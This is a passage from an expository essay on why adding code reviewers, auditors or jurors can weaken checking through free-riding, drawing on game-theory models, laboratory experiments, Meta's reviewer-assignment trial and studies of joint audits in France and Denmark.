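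When s = 1, the pair misses 10 per cent of errors whether or not the company names anyone. When s = 2, Omar would keep checking even if the company named Ruth, because the first bit of care would cost him only 1 per cent of L. Taking him off the job would raise the all-miss probability from 4.6 back to 10 per cent. So a company should name one reviewer and excuse the rest only if free-riding has already made the team worse than one person, and doing so can at best restore that one person's performance.

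Two people who often work together may also solve this problem without being told to. At s = 0.5, if Omar's miss rate rises by 1 per cent, Ruth's best response is to cut hers by 2 per cent. His best response is then to let his rise by another 4 per cent, and they continue adjusting in this way until she does all the work. The damage is therefore more likely among reviewers who rarely meet, or who can't tell how carefully the others read.

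### Larger groups in the laboratory

Psychologists had noticed something similar before Diekmann. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané staged a seizure and found that people were less likely to report it if they thought others could hear it too, which is known as the bystander effect. But as Kopányi-Peuker points out, each group contained only one real subject, and the rest were assistants. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a larger group was less likely to help the victim, which is what a company adding reviewers needs to know.

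*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) used real people in every position. Groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12 played the game 20 times. Each player received 1 if anybody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2, so K was 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. As the theory predicts, people volunteered less often in larger groups. But larger groups were also less likely to end up without a volunteer, whereas the theory predicts that they would be more likely to.

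| Group size | Each volunteers: theory | Each volunteers: estimate | Nobody volunteers: theory | Nobody volunteers: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

The estimated volunteering rates come from a reanalysis of the data, *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, and are a fitted model's predictions, not raw counts. The last column is calculated from these rates, assuming that people decide independently. In the model, people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the two options are close in value. These mistakes pull everyone's volunteering rate towards 50 per cent. In a group of twelve, people therefore volunteer more often than they would without mistakes, which makes the group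 more likely to get the one volunteer it needs.

This doesn't show that a company can safely add a second reviewer, because the experiment had no groups of one. A lone player would have earned 0.8 by volunteering and 0.2 by refusing, so would presumably have volunteered almost every time, and even the group of twelve did badly by comparison.

The players also had 20 rounds to learn. Kopányi-Peuker's 648 subjects in Amsterdam and Valencia decided only once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received €10 if anybody volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 31 per cent volunteered in groups of three and 20 to 23 per cent in larger groups. The theory predicts about 5 per cent for a group of 15. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, but only 67 per cent of the groups of three did at the lower cost, and only 41 per cent at the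 higher cost.

People in large groups volunteer much more than the theory predicts. The small groups are a better guide for a company choosing between one, two and three reviewers, and a third of them failed at a task that would have earned a lone player €5. The large groups never failed, but that result rests on few cases, since there were only six groups of 15 at each cost and one group of each of the two largest sizes.

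### Reviewers who wouldn't check even when alone

The model also assumes that a lone reviewer always does the job. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) drops this assumption. Only a share g of people are ever willing to do the task, so a lone reviewer reads a change with probability g.

In a team, willing reviewers read more often when more of their colleagues are unwilling, because Ruth is still indifferent between reading and skipping only when the chance that all her colleagues skip is K. The chance that nobody reads a change therefore stays at K^(n/(n−1)), unless so few people are willing that all of them read everything. So a team does worse than one person only if g is greater than 1 − K^(n/(n−1)).

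With K = 0.2, the threshold is 96 per cent for two reviewers and 91 per cent for three. Adding Omar therefore reduces protection only if a typical reviewer, working alone, would do the job more than 96 per cent of the time. The threshold is much lower when checking is barely worth the effort. It is 36 per cent for two reviewers with K = 0.8.

This also changes the case for naming one person. Suppose K is 0.2 and nine reviewers in ten are willing. If the company names Ruth, there is a 10 per cent chance that she is unwilling, which is too small to make checking worthwhile for Omar. As a result, 90 per cent of changes are read. If the company names nobody, 96 per cent are read. Naming someone may make that person more willing, but the company should have some evidence that it does.

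Campos-Mercade tested the idea with 378 subjects in Hamburg. One, two or three people, each with €10, decided separately whether to pay €3. If at least one paid, a recipient who had nothing received €5. Over the whole experiment, people paid 56 per cent of the time when alone, 43 per cent in pairs and 36 per cent in threes.

In the part of the experiment most relevant to reviewers, people who had already paid when alone joined a pool of six and learned how many of the others had done the same. In some pools most people had paid, and in others most had refused. When they decided alone again, about 85 per cent paid in either kind of pool. In pairs, 69 per cent paid if most of the pool had refused earlier, but only 52 per cent if most had paid. In groups of three, the figures were 60 and 40 per cent. The cost and the benefit to the recipient were the same in both pools, so this is good evidence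 that people do less when they have reason to trust their colleagues. One person alone was more likely than a group to help the recipient when most of the pool was willing, but less likely when few were.

Campos-Mercade also reviewed 80 earlier studies of bystanders. A group was more likely to help than a lone person in 48 of them, and less likely in 32. On average, groups were more likely to help until the lone person's rate of helping reached about 80 per cent, and less likely above that. The figure comes largely from studies of strangers in need of help, so a company shouldn't use it as a rule for code review, but it does suggest that a second reviewer is most likely to do harm when the first is already reliable.

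These experiments can't easily distinguish free-riding from a weaker sense of responsibility, since both make people do less. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) uses timing to help separate them. A "victim" started with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander gave up 4 points to stop the loss. The 80 subjects took part in groups with one, two or four bystanders, who chose in advance how long to wait for somebody else to act.

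| Bystanders | Help at once | Never help | Victims who get help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 93% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 98% |

Most of the change in groups came from people who were still willing to help but waited, hoping that someone else would go first. Only a few more people refused to help, whereas more should have if people simply felt less responsible in a group. Victims still did better with more bystanders, because a lone bystander was quite often someone who never helped. In a company, the equivalent of this waiting would be a change that sits in a queue while each reviewer leaves it for the others.

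### A real task, with teams of up to 300

Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, used a task much closer to reviewing. They hired more than 2,000 people on a German online labour platform to rate 30 user comments each, partly for hate speech. They then asked each team for a volunteer to rate 30 more comments, to help the researchers judge the quality of the team's ratings. If at least one member volunteered, everyone in the team received another €0.90.

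Between 51 and 55 per cent of workers volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. They knew how big their team was, since 93 per cent could recall its size afterwards. They also responded to incentives, with 68 per cent volunteering when the bonus depended only on their own decision and 27 per cent when there was no bonus. So working in a team made people less willing to volunteer, but making the team a hundred times larger had no further effect. A second experiment with 2,733 people produced almost the same rates.

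These rates imply that nobody volunteers about 12 per cent of the time in teams of three, compared with the 32 per cent of the time that a lone worker who is paid for the job doesn't do it. As Campos-Mercade explains, the team does better because a lone worker is far from certain to do the job. But in a team of 300, more than 150 people volunteer for a job that needs one.

Workers who expected a teammate to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of what free-riding would produce. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people don't want to look lazy compared with their teammates. Another possibility is that workers who were inclined to volunteer expected others to do the same, since these beliefs weren't randomly assigned.

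The purpose of the work may also affect free-riding. In a follow-up with 338 people, some learned that nobody would use the extra ratings. Among them, 72 per cent volunteered in teams of 3 and 55 per cent in teams of 30. When the ratings had a scientific use, the figures were 73 and 64 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Hillenbrand and colleagues conclude that a purpose weakens strategic thinking. This is plausible but not established, because with only about 85 people in each condition, a 17-point drop is hard to distinguish from a 9-point drop. If they are right, reviewers who think their approval is a formality should free-ride more than those who think it matters.

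None of these experiments measured how carefully the volunteers worked. They provide some evidence about the all-or-nothing model, but they don't show which of Cheng's cost curves applies to a reviewer who has already opened the file.

### Meta's trial of naming a reviewer

At Meta, an engineer can send a code change for review to a named colleague or to a whole team, and one person's acceptance is enough for it to go ahead. Meta's code review team suspected that changes sent only to a team waited longer because each member expected another to pick them up. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* what happened when the company named an individual reviewer.

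The trial ran in spring 2023 and covered about 12,500 authors, whom Meta split randomly into two equal groups. In one group, changes sent to a team went to the team as before. In the other, software also picked one person at random from the three reviewers it ranked most suitable. The ranking relied mainly on how much time people had spent looking at the author's earlier changes and how many reviews they usually received.

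Naming someone reduced the time changes spent in review by 11.6 per cent. This measure includes time spent waiting for a reviewer but excludes the author's time reworking the code. Meta also tracked how long reviewers looked at each change, in case the named people hurried through the extra work, and found no statistically significant difference. One developer worried that the new assignments would take attention away from other changes. Rigby and colleagues checked the changes that already had a named reviewer and found they took no longer than before. Meta then adopted the system for every change sent only to a team.

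The random assignment is strong evidence that the new system sped up reviews. Naming a person may not be the only reason, because the software also chose someone who was likely to know the author's work. A trial that picked any team member at random would have separated the two effects. Meta also did not report how many errors got through, and a reviewer can keep a page open for the usual time without reading it closely.

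Ruth and Omar's situation also differs from Meta's. A change at Meta can't go ahead until somebody accepts it, so if every member of the team waits for the others, everyone can see the delay. Ruth and Omar must both approve a change, so Omar can't leave it to Ruth, but he can approve it unread without causing any delay.

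## When the sum, the weakest or the best effort decides

So far Ruth and Omar have read the same change, and either could stop an error that the other missed. The company could instead give Ruth only the code that takes payments and Omar only the code that tracks stock. Omar's care would then be no substitute for Ruth's. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules, under which a group's shared result depends on the sum of its members' efforts, on the smallest effort or on the largest.

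*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applies these rules to computer systems and explains them with city walls. If everyone works on one wall, its strength depends on their total effort. If the wall varies in height, the city's safety depends on the lowest point. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

The sum rule fits reviewers who all search the whole change, if an hour of searching by any of them catches the same share of the remaining errors. The weakest-link rule fits a security review in which each person checks a part that nobody else sees, because an attacker can get in through the part checked least carefully. The best-shot rule fits reviewers who all work down the same checklist in the same order. Whoever gets furthest finds everything the others found, so only the most thorough check counts.

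### Equilibrium and optimum under each rule

In Varian's model, each person chooses the effort that maximizes their own benefit minus their own cost. Suppose a working system is worth 10 to each person, a unit of effort costs 1, and the system works with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is the sum of the efforts, the smallest effort or the largest effort, depending on the case. Each additional 0.69 units of x halve the probability of failure, and 2.3 units reduce it to 10 per cent.

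Under the sum rule, a small increase in effort is worth 10e^(−x) per unit to the person who makes it. People stop adding effort when this equals the cost of 1, so e^(−x) is 0.1 and the system works 90 per cent of the time. This condition doesn't depend on the number of people, so extra reviewers don't change the reliability, as in Cheng's model with an elasticity of 1. But each unit of effort benefits everyone, so the optimum for n people requires n × 10e^(−x) = 1. The failure rate is then 1/(10n), which means a reliability of 95 per cent for two people and 98 per cent for five.

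The optimum rises with n because each new person also loses 10 if the system fails. That would be true of five firms relying on the same software. If the reviewers' only stake is a fine, the company should calculate the optimum from its own damage, which doesn't grow when it hires Omar.

Under the weakest-link rule, working harder than the least careful person achieves nothing. Matching that person is worthwhile up to 2.3 units, so any common level of effort from 0 to 2.3 is an equilibrium. If everyone does slightly more, the group gives up n per unit and gains n × 10e^(−x). Since n cancels, the optimum is again 90 per cent, and the best equilibrium is efficient for a group of any size. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

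The low-effort equilibria are much worse than the best one. If everybody does 0.69 units, the system works half the time, and nobody can improve it alone. In a correction to the original article, Hirshleifer (1985) treated the highest effort level in the range as the equilibrium. Varian also considered it the likely outcome, since everyone prefers it.

Under best shot, one person does 2.3 units of work and the rest do nothing, because the system already works 90 per cent of the time without their effort. At the optimum, one person also does all the work, but does more of it. Varian therefore treats best shot as equivalent to the sum rule, whereas Hirshleifer found that it makes the shortage of effort worse.

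It can be worse if nobody knows who will do the thorough check. Each person then picks an effort level at random. Extra effort beyond x helps Ruth only if Omar has done less than x. In a symmetric equilibrium, the probability that he has done less must be e^x/10, so that her gain from extra effort equals her cost. Each does nothing 10 per cent of the time and otherwise does up to 2.3 units. Their total effort averages 2.8 units, more than the 2.3 that one person would do, but the system works only 81 per cent of the time because much of the effort goes into checks less thorough than the other person's.

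| Rule | People | Reliability in equilibrium | Optimal reliability | Total effort at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 90% | 95% | 3.0 |
| Sum | 5 | 90% | 98% | 3.9 |
| Weakest link | 2 | Anything from 0 to 90% | 90% | 4.6 |
| Weakest link | 5 | Anything from 0 to 90% | 90% | 11.5 |
| Best shot | 2 | 90% if one person does it, 81% if both choose at random | 95% | 3.0 |
| Best shot | 5 | 90% if one person does it, 72% if all choose at random | 98% | 3.9 |

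Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules in the laboratory, with players moving one after another. As they expected, people free-rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

### Splitting a change into parts

The weakest-link result is less reassuring for ordinary bugs than for attacks. Suppose Ruth's half and Omar's half each contain a bug that would break the shop. The shop works only if both reviewers catch their bugs, so its reliability is the product of their success rates, not the lower of the two. With the same figures, each reviewer succeeds 89 per cent of the time in the best equilibrium, and the shop works 79 per cent of the time. The optimum is 90 per cent. Ruth's extra care now helps Omar even if he doesn't match it, but she ignores that benefit when she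 decides how careful to be.

Splitting the work has an advantage that neither Hirshleifer's rules nor Varian's model captures. When the stock code fails, the company knows that only Omar checked it. It can charge him alone, so his reason to be careful no longer depends on what Ruth does. The drawback is that only one reviewer has a chance to catch each error.

### Who works when people differ

Suppose a working system is worth 20 to Ruth and still 10 to Omar. Under the sum rule, Ruth wants a reliability of 95 per cent and Omar is satisfied with 90. Ruth does all 3 units of work, because after that another unit would be worth only 0.5 to Omar. Varian shows that the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work unless two people are tied.

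That may be the wrong person, because whoever has the lowest cost should do the work, however little they care about the result. If the system were worth 40 to Ruth but each unit of effort cost her 2, she would still do everything and reach 95 per cent, at a cost of 6. Omar could reach the optimum of 98 per cent at a cost of 3.9.

Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the lowest ratio sets the limit. Omar won't go above 90 per cent, and Ruth gains nothing by going further than he does. This assumes that each knows how far the other will go. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link" Aggregator Function* finds that when people don't know each other's costs, even the best equilibrium is inefficient.

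These differences change the effect of adding people. Suppose half of all reviewers resemble Ruth and half resemble Omar, and the company picks them at random. Under the sum rule, five reviewers achieve 95 per cent unless all five are like Omar, which happens in one team in 32. Under the weakest-link rule, they achieve at most 90 per cent unless all five are like Ruth, which is equally rare. Varian concludes that larger teams become more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. A company that can't tell who is conscientious therefore has a reason to let several people search the whole change, even though most of them will free-ride.

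In the best-shot case, the person with the highest ratio may leave the work to someone else, although Varian says that person will do it. If Omar does 2.3 units, Ruth gets 18 without doing any work. Doing the whole job herself would give her 19 − 3 = 16, so she leaves it to him. Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013), in *Top guns may not fire*, prove a similar result for groups that compete for a prize. At most one member of each group makes an effort, and that member may value the prize less than an idle colleague does.

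### Who should go first

Ruth and Omar could also review in sequence, with the second reviewer seeing how much the first has done. Under the sum rule, the second reviewer then raises the total to the level they personally want.

If Omar goes first, he does nothing, because he knows that Ruth will do all 3 units. Reliability is 95 per cent, as it is when they choose at the same time. If Ruth goes first, she gets 18 by doing nothing, because Omar will then do 2.3 units, but only 16 by doing 3 units herself. She therefore does nothing, and reliability falls to 90 per cent. She would do the work herself only if she valued the system nearly five times as much as Omar does.

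When Ruth and Omar work at the same time, she can't get away with doing nothing, because he knows she would step in if he left the system at 90 per cent. Going first lets her commit to doing nothing. So under the sum rule, reviewing in sequence never raises reliability and sometimes lowers it. Varian advises letting the less motivated person go first. The result depends on the second reviewer seeing the first one's effort, which a bare approval doesn't reveal, and on the first reviewer being unable to return later to do more.

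Under the weakest-link rule, it helps if the reviewers work in sequence. The first reviewer knows that the second will match any effort up to the level the second wants, so the first has no reason to settle for a bad equilibrium, and only the best one remains.

Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, tested the sum rule with 192 students in Nottingham. Each student had 17 tokens to keep or put into an account that paid both members of a pair, but paid one of them more. In one version of the game, the predicted total was 15 tokens if the two chose at the same time or the lower-paid student went first, and 6 if the higher-paid student went first. The actual averages were 14.3 when they chose at the same time, 13.3 when the lower-paid student went first and 10.2 when the higher-paid student did. Only the last was significantly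 lower than the others, so the order mattered in the way Varian expected, but by less.

The students also shared the burden more evenly than the theory predicts. When the less motivated student went first, the second student gave less than the most profitable amount in 49 per cent of games, often to punish a partner who had given almost nothing. A reviewer who visibly skimps on checking therefore can't be sure that a colleague will make up the difference.

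### Who should pay for a failure

Naming one responsible reviewer can at best restore that person's own performance, which is 90 per cent in the original example where both value the system at 10. Varian shows that a fine can do better. Under the sum rule, the person who can prevent failures most cheaply should pay a fine equal to everyone else's losses. If that is Ruth, a failure costs her 10 directly and another 10 in fines. She therefore maximizes

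10 × P − 10 × (1 − P) − x,

where P is the probability that the system works. (The formula printed in Varian's chapter adds the fine instead of subtracting it, but the conclusion is correct.) One more unit of effort is now worth 20e^(−x) to her, so she works until reliability reaches the optimum of 95 per cent. With five people, the fine would be 40 and reliability would be 98 per cent.

Ruth could pay the fine to Omar. He would then lose nothing from a failure and do no work, but he doesn't need to do any. This balances the budget without contradicting Holmström's theorem, which applies only when efficiency requires work from everyone. Varian calls the result "somewhat delicate", because if the payment exceeded Omar's loss, he would prefer the system to fail.

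Under the weakest-link rule, the system depends on the effort of both, so compensating Omar for every failure would remove his reason to do his part. Varian instead proposes a standard of due care, under which only someone who falls short pays for the other's losses after a failure. If the system is worth 20 to Ruth and 10 to Omar, the optimal standard is 2.7 units of effort each, which makes the system work 93 per cent of the time. If Ruth meets the standard and Omar does not, a failure costs him his own 10 plus Ruth's 20, so he gains by doing more.

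With the standard, both of them also know which of the many equilibria to expect. But somebody has to establish after a failure how careful each person was, so the rule is practical only if the company can define due care as steps that leave a record, such as running a specified set of tests.

### Weakest-link groups in the laboratory

In 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the first experiment on whether people reach the best weakest-link equilibrium. Each player chose a whole number from 1 to 7, representing effort, without talking to the others. Players earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number in the group, minus $0.10 times their own number. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Someone who chose 7 while another player chose 1 earned only $0.10.

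Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds, learning the lowest number after each. According to Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2011), in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, no group ever had a minimum above 4. After the third round, it was 1 in every group. Yet 12 of 14 pairs who kept the same partner reached 7. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), combined these results with those of later experiments:

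| Group size | Groups | Minimum of 7 in the fifth round | Minimum of 1 in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The problem in these groups was doubt about what others would choose, not free-riding, since a player can't benefit from others' effort without matching it. Choosing a number one higher costs $0.10 and earns $0.20 if everyone else goes at least as high, so it pays only if the chance of that is above one half. In a pair, a player only has to think the other person is more likely than not to do it. In a group of 15, each of the 14 others must be at least 95 per cent likely to do it, if they decide independently.

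The drop from two people to three is large, and it is the most relevant one for a company that splits a review into parts. The success of pairs also depends on the partners staying together. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006) reports that Van Huyck and colleagues' players failed to coordinate on 7 when they met a different partner each time. In *Coordination Games Played by Children and Teenagers* (Glätzle-Rützler, Sutter and Zoller, 2024), 718 Austrian schoolchildren played a simpler game once in a pair and once in a group of five. They chose the efficient option more often in pairs, but only about a fifth of all choices were efficient.

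But large groups don't always fail. *Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game* (Engelmann and Normann, 2010) found that groups of six in Copenhagen often reached the best equilibrium, and that groups with a higher share of Danes did better. Devetag and Ortmann conclude from their survey that failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They point to experiments in which people did better when effort cost less, success paid more or the game lasted longer. The poor results for large groups are therefore best read as a warning about strangers who can't talk to each other, which describes only a minority of review teams.

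Weber built large groups that worked by starting with a pair and adding people slowly. In nine sessions, newcomers had seen the results of all earlier rounds. Three of these groups still had a minimum of 7 when they reached twelve members, and two others held a minimum of at least 3 for two rounds or more. All three groups whose newcomers hadn't seen the earlier results fell to a minimum of 1, as did all five groups that started with twelve. So a company adding reviewers to a successful pair should show them the pair's record.

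Letting members respond to a slacker also helps. In experiments by Riedl and colleagues, players could choose whom to interact with, and groups reached full efficiency whatever their size. High performers excluded low performers in the early rounds, and the low performers then learned to do more. *Coordination through Bargaining in Weakest-link Games* (Baranski, Lozano and Nikiforakis, 2025) found that groups coordinated better when they bargained over the proceeds than when they shared them equally.

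A simple instruction may be enough for a stable team. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit told players in Auckland to choose the highest effort. The instruction worked in groups that stayed together, if someone also read it aloud so that everyone knew the others had heard it. It failed in groups whose members changed every round, where only a bonus for good performance got people to coordinate. A company that rotates its reviewers, or fills gaps with temporary staff, is closer to the groups with changing members.

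## Joint auditors and committees: several monitors, one verdict

Ruth and Omar each give their own approval, so the company knows what each of them concluded. In a joint audit, by contrast, two accounting firms examine a company's accounts and sign one report, for which both are responsible. France has required joint audits of listed companies since 1966. According to *Effects of and experiences with joint audit* (Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland, 2021), a review for the Dutch finance ministry, the French parliament mainly wanted to make fraud harder and to stop auditors colluding with managers. In 2010 the European Commission suggested joint audits for listed companies across Europe, partly to help smaller firms compete with the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). It later dropped the idea.

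### A large firm with a small partner

*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) presents the first theoretical model of joint audits. It finds that two firms do not always gather more evidence than one, contrary to the usual argument for joint audits. In the model, each firm chooses how precise its evidence will be. More precise evidence costs more to gather but makes a misstatement in the accounts less likely. The firms share the cost of any misstatement in lawsuits and lost reputation. A large firm can increase its precision more cheaply than a small one, and it bears a larger share of the cost of a misstatement.

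Two large firms together produce evidence exactly as precise as one large firm would alone, for a lower fee. A large firm and a small one together produce less precise evidence than the large firm would alone. This mixed pair also charges less than the large firm would alone if the small firm is nearly as efficient and the large firm bears most of the cost of a misstatement.

A simple example with invented figures follows the same pattern. Suppose misstatements would cost the auditors €100,000 on average if nobody gathered any evidence, and each unit of evidence lowers this loss by €6,000. Each unit is harder to get than the last, so a large firm's marginal cost is €1,000 times the number of units it already has. A small firm's marginal cost is twice as high.

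A large firm working alone bears the whole loss, so it gathers evidence until its marginal cost reaches €6,000, which happens at 6 units. If two large firms split the loss evenly, another unit is worth €3,000 to each, and each stops at 3. If a large firm bears two-thirds of the loss and a small firm one-third, another unit is worth €4,000 to the large firm, which stops at 4, and €2,000 to the small firm, which stops at 1.

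| Auditors | Units of evidence | Cost of gathering it | Expected loss | Fee that covers both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large firm | 6 | €18,000 | €64,000 | €82,000 |
| Two large firms | 3 + 3 = 6 | €9,000 | €64,000 | €73,000 |
| One large, one small | 4 + 1 = 5 | €9,000 | €70,000 | €79,000 |

Two large firms are cheaper because each gathers only the easy units. If each had to pay the full loss, each would gather 6 units, for a total of 12, so free-riding cancels the entire gain in precision. The mixed pair does even worse, because a third of the liability falls on a firm that gathers only half as much evidence in response as a large firm would.

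One large firm and two gather the same total evidence in this example because marginal cost rises in proportion to the evidence a firm has. If it rose more steeply, two large firms would gather more in total than one, and if it rose less steeply they would gather less. The results in Cheng's model depended on the cost curve in much the same way. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* also leaves out the fixed cost of coordinating two firms, which could cancel the saving in fees.

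### What happened in France and Denmark

Most studies of joint audits measure quality by abnormal accruals, the part of a company's profit that rests on accounting estimates and that its business doesn't explain. Large abnormal accruals can be a sign that managers are manipulating the accounts. Dijkgraaf and colleagues report a comparison of France with Italy and the UK between 2007 and 2011, in which French companies paid about 40 per cent more for their audits but had similar abnormal accruals.

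Denmark's experience is more informative than comparisons between countries, which differ in many ways besides their audit rules. Denmark required joint audits from 1930 until 2005, and most companies gave them up when they could. By 2009 only 19 of 182 Danish companies had more than one auditor. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen studied listed non-financial companies there from 2002 to 2010. They found that joint audits cost more, but the difference in abnormal accruals was not statistically significant. Another Danish study found that companies switching to a single auditor paid less only in the first year, and only if one of the two audit firms had previously done most of the work.

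So a second firm seems to add little to quality, which is roughly what the model predicts for two large firms. The model fits the evidence on fees less well, since joint audits usually cost more, perhaps because of coordination costs it leaves out. The evidence on mixed pairs is also inconsistent. One French study found the best quality when both firms belonged to the Big Four, but another found that mixed pairs did better.

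How firms split the work may also affect audit quality. Haak, Muraz and Zieseniß found that in Danish joint audits between 2009 and 2012, a more even split was associated with lower quality, and they suggest free-riding or difficulties in coordination as the reason. If they are right, the French rules may do some harm, because the regulator, H3C, treats a split of up to 60–40 as balanced and doesn't allow 90–10. But a very uneven split would make it easier for one firm to simply sign the other's work, which H3C has to prevent.

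Abnormal accruals are a crude measure, and a second auditor could catch an occasional large fraud without changing the average much. H3C believes joint audits improve quality and notes that France has had relatively few large accounting scandals, though it has never tested the effect. Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026), in *Mandated joint audits*, provide new evidence for this view. In a large sample of European companies, they found that the higher French fees went with lower audit risk, and they conclude that the fees pay for extra work. Their tests of auditors' warnings that a company may fail support the same conclusion. This evidence seriously challenges the view that French companies pay more for nothing, but it depends on comparing France with other countries.

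### Companies that chose two auditors

The earlier evidence most favourable to joint audits comes from Sweden, where they are voluntary for most companies. Zerni, Haapamäki and colleagues found in 2012 that companies with two audit firms reported their profits more cautiously, had lower abnormal accruals and received better credit ratings. These companies also paid substantially higher audit fees.

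The effect of the second auditor is hard to isolate because these companies chose to have two. A company with sound accounts has less to fear from a second firm and may hire one to impress investors. Zerni and colleagues compared privately held companies with similar ones that had a single auditor, but could match them only on characteristics in their data. There were too few listed companies to match in this way. The Danish results are therefore better evidence about the effect of making joint audits compulsory, because the law there changed for everyone at once.

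Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander avoided the selection problem with an experiment, published in 2019. They asked senior auditors and partners at a Big Four firm in the Netherlands to judge whether a company could stay in business. Some worked under a joint audit, some expected a review within their own firm and some expected no review. Those who expected an internal review were significantly more sceptical than the other two groups, and those in the joint audit were the least sceptical.

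The three groups considered the same number of facts and took about the same time, so the auditors in the joint audit don't seem to have skipped work in the hope that the other firm would do it. Hoos and colleagues suggest that sharing responsibility made them less wary of a bad outcome. If so, a company that records only how long its reviewers spend on a change could miss the problem.

Some promoters of joint audits also sell them. The French accounting firm Mazars runs an online "Joint audit knowledge centre" that presents *Joint Audit & quality, a study by Oliver Marnet* (2021). The study argues that a second firm reduces cognitive bias and makes auditors more sceptical, the opposite of what Hoos and colleagues found. According to research cited by Dijkgraaf and colleagues, the French law requiring joint audits probably saved Mazars as a major competitor. The Big Four have the opposite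 interest, since their share of Danish audits grew after Denmark abolished the requirement.

### A juror's chance of being decisive

Joint auditors have to agree on a report, but a committee can settle its differences by a vote. The French mathematician Condorcet argued in 1785 that a majority of a larger group is more likely to be right, provided each member is more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. American judges have also said that juries of six are inferior to juries of twelve. Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, objected that jurors also have to pay attention, and that each has less reason to do so on a larger jury.

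*A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem* (Bag, Levine and Spencer, 2005) works through an example in which the defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. An attentive juror reaches the right conclusion 75 per cent of the time, and an inattentive one abstains. Each juror gains 1 from a correct verdict and loses 0.1 by being attentive. The majority decides, and a coin toss settles ties.

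A lone juror who pays attention raises the chance of a correct verdict from 50 to 75 per cent, a gain worth 0.25, which easily justifies the effort. If one juror is already paying attention, a second who does so leaves the chance at 75 per cent. When they agree, the verdict is the one the first juror would have given alone, and when they disagree, a coin toss decides the verdict.

A third juror makes a difference only if the other two disagree, which happens 37.5 per cent of the time. In those cases, an attentive third juror raises the chance of a correct verdict from 50 to 75 per cent, so paying attention is worth 0.375 × 0.25 = 0.094, slightly less than the effort it takes. Three attentive jurors would be right 84 per cent of the time, but each would be better off not paying attention.

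In the symmetric equilibrium, each juror pays attention at random, just often enough that attention is worth 0.1 on average. The formulas in the paper give these results:

| Jurors | Chance that each pays attention | Attentive jurors on average | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts if all paid attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 75.0% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 1.20 | 71.0% | 75% |
| 3 | 42% | 1.27 | 70.9% | 84% |
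| 5 | 25% | 1.24 | 69.9% | 90% |

Accuracy keeps falling up to twelve jurors, the largest jury Bag and colleagues considered. In Mukhopadhaya's version of the model, a jury in which nobody paid attention has no chance of being right, rather than an even chance. Under that assumption, and with the same figures, the best jury has three members.

Bag and colleagues also found a way for a large jury to avoid the loss. If one juror is always attentive and the others never are, no juror gains by changing behaviour, and the jury is right 75 per cent of the time whatever its size. This is the same solution as naming one responsible reviewer in the volunteer's dilemma.

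The voting rule also affects how much each member learns. Persico (2004), in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, showed that a rule requiring near-unanimity to change the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. Under a unanimity rule, a juror can affect the verdict only if all the others have voted to convict. On a jury of three, the other two both vote to convict 31 per cent of the time if each is right 75 per cent of the time, and 45 per cent if each is right 95 per cent of the time. Persico's result suggests that a unanimity rule like Ruth and Omar's suits reviewers whose careful judgements are usually right.

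### How much an oversized committee loses

Koriyama and Szentes (2009), in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, agree that a committee can be too large, but prove that under certain conditions the excess does little harm. In their model, N people all want the same decision, and k of them sit on a committee. Each member decides whether to gather one independent piece of evidence at a fixed cost, c. The members then pool their evidence and make the best decision it allows.

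Let g(n) be the value to each person of one more piece of evidence when the committee already has n. Koriyama and Szentes assume that g(n + 1)/g(n) rises with n, which means that the percentage drop in value from each piece of evidence to the next gets smaller.

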